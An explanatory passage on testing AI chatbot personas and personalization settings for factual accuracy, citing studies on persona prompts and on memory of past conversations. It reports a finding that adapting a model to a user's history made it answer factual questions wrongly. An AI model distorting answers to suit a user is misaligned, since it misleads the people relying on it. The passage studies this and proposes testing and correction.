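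A developer can also put accuracy above style in the instructions. The prompt in *PersonaFactory* (2026) ranks correctness and safety above the persona's style and forbids inventing facts to fit the persona. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* also forbids made-up facts and sources. Both are examples of good design, but they don't show that such instructions work. The best evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, whose prompt helped GPT-4o-mini, but that result is for only one model, so a business should test its own prompt.

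Testing each persona separately shows which ones are safe to offer, though it doesn't prevent errors. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, often made even the largest models perform worse. Instructions meant to prevent this helped the most capable models but often failed with smaller ones. A business that renames its chatbot should therefore run the test again, even if nothing else has changed.

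The test should also include any memory of past conversations. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that adapting a model to a user's history could make it give wrong answers to factual questions that it otherwise got right. The paper's correction method uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether personalization is distorting an answer. It improved accuracy while keeping the personalized behaviour.

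Testing every combination of settings would be impractical. Seven personalities and four controls with three positions each give 567 versions of ChatGPT, before counting memories and custom instructions. OpenAI could start with the seven personalities at their normal settings, add the most common combinations, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its default tone.
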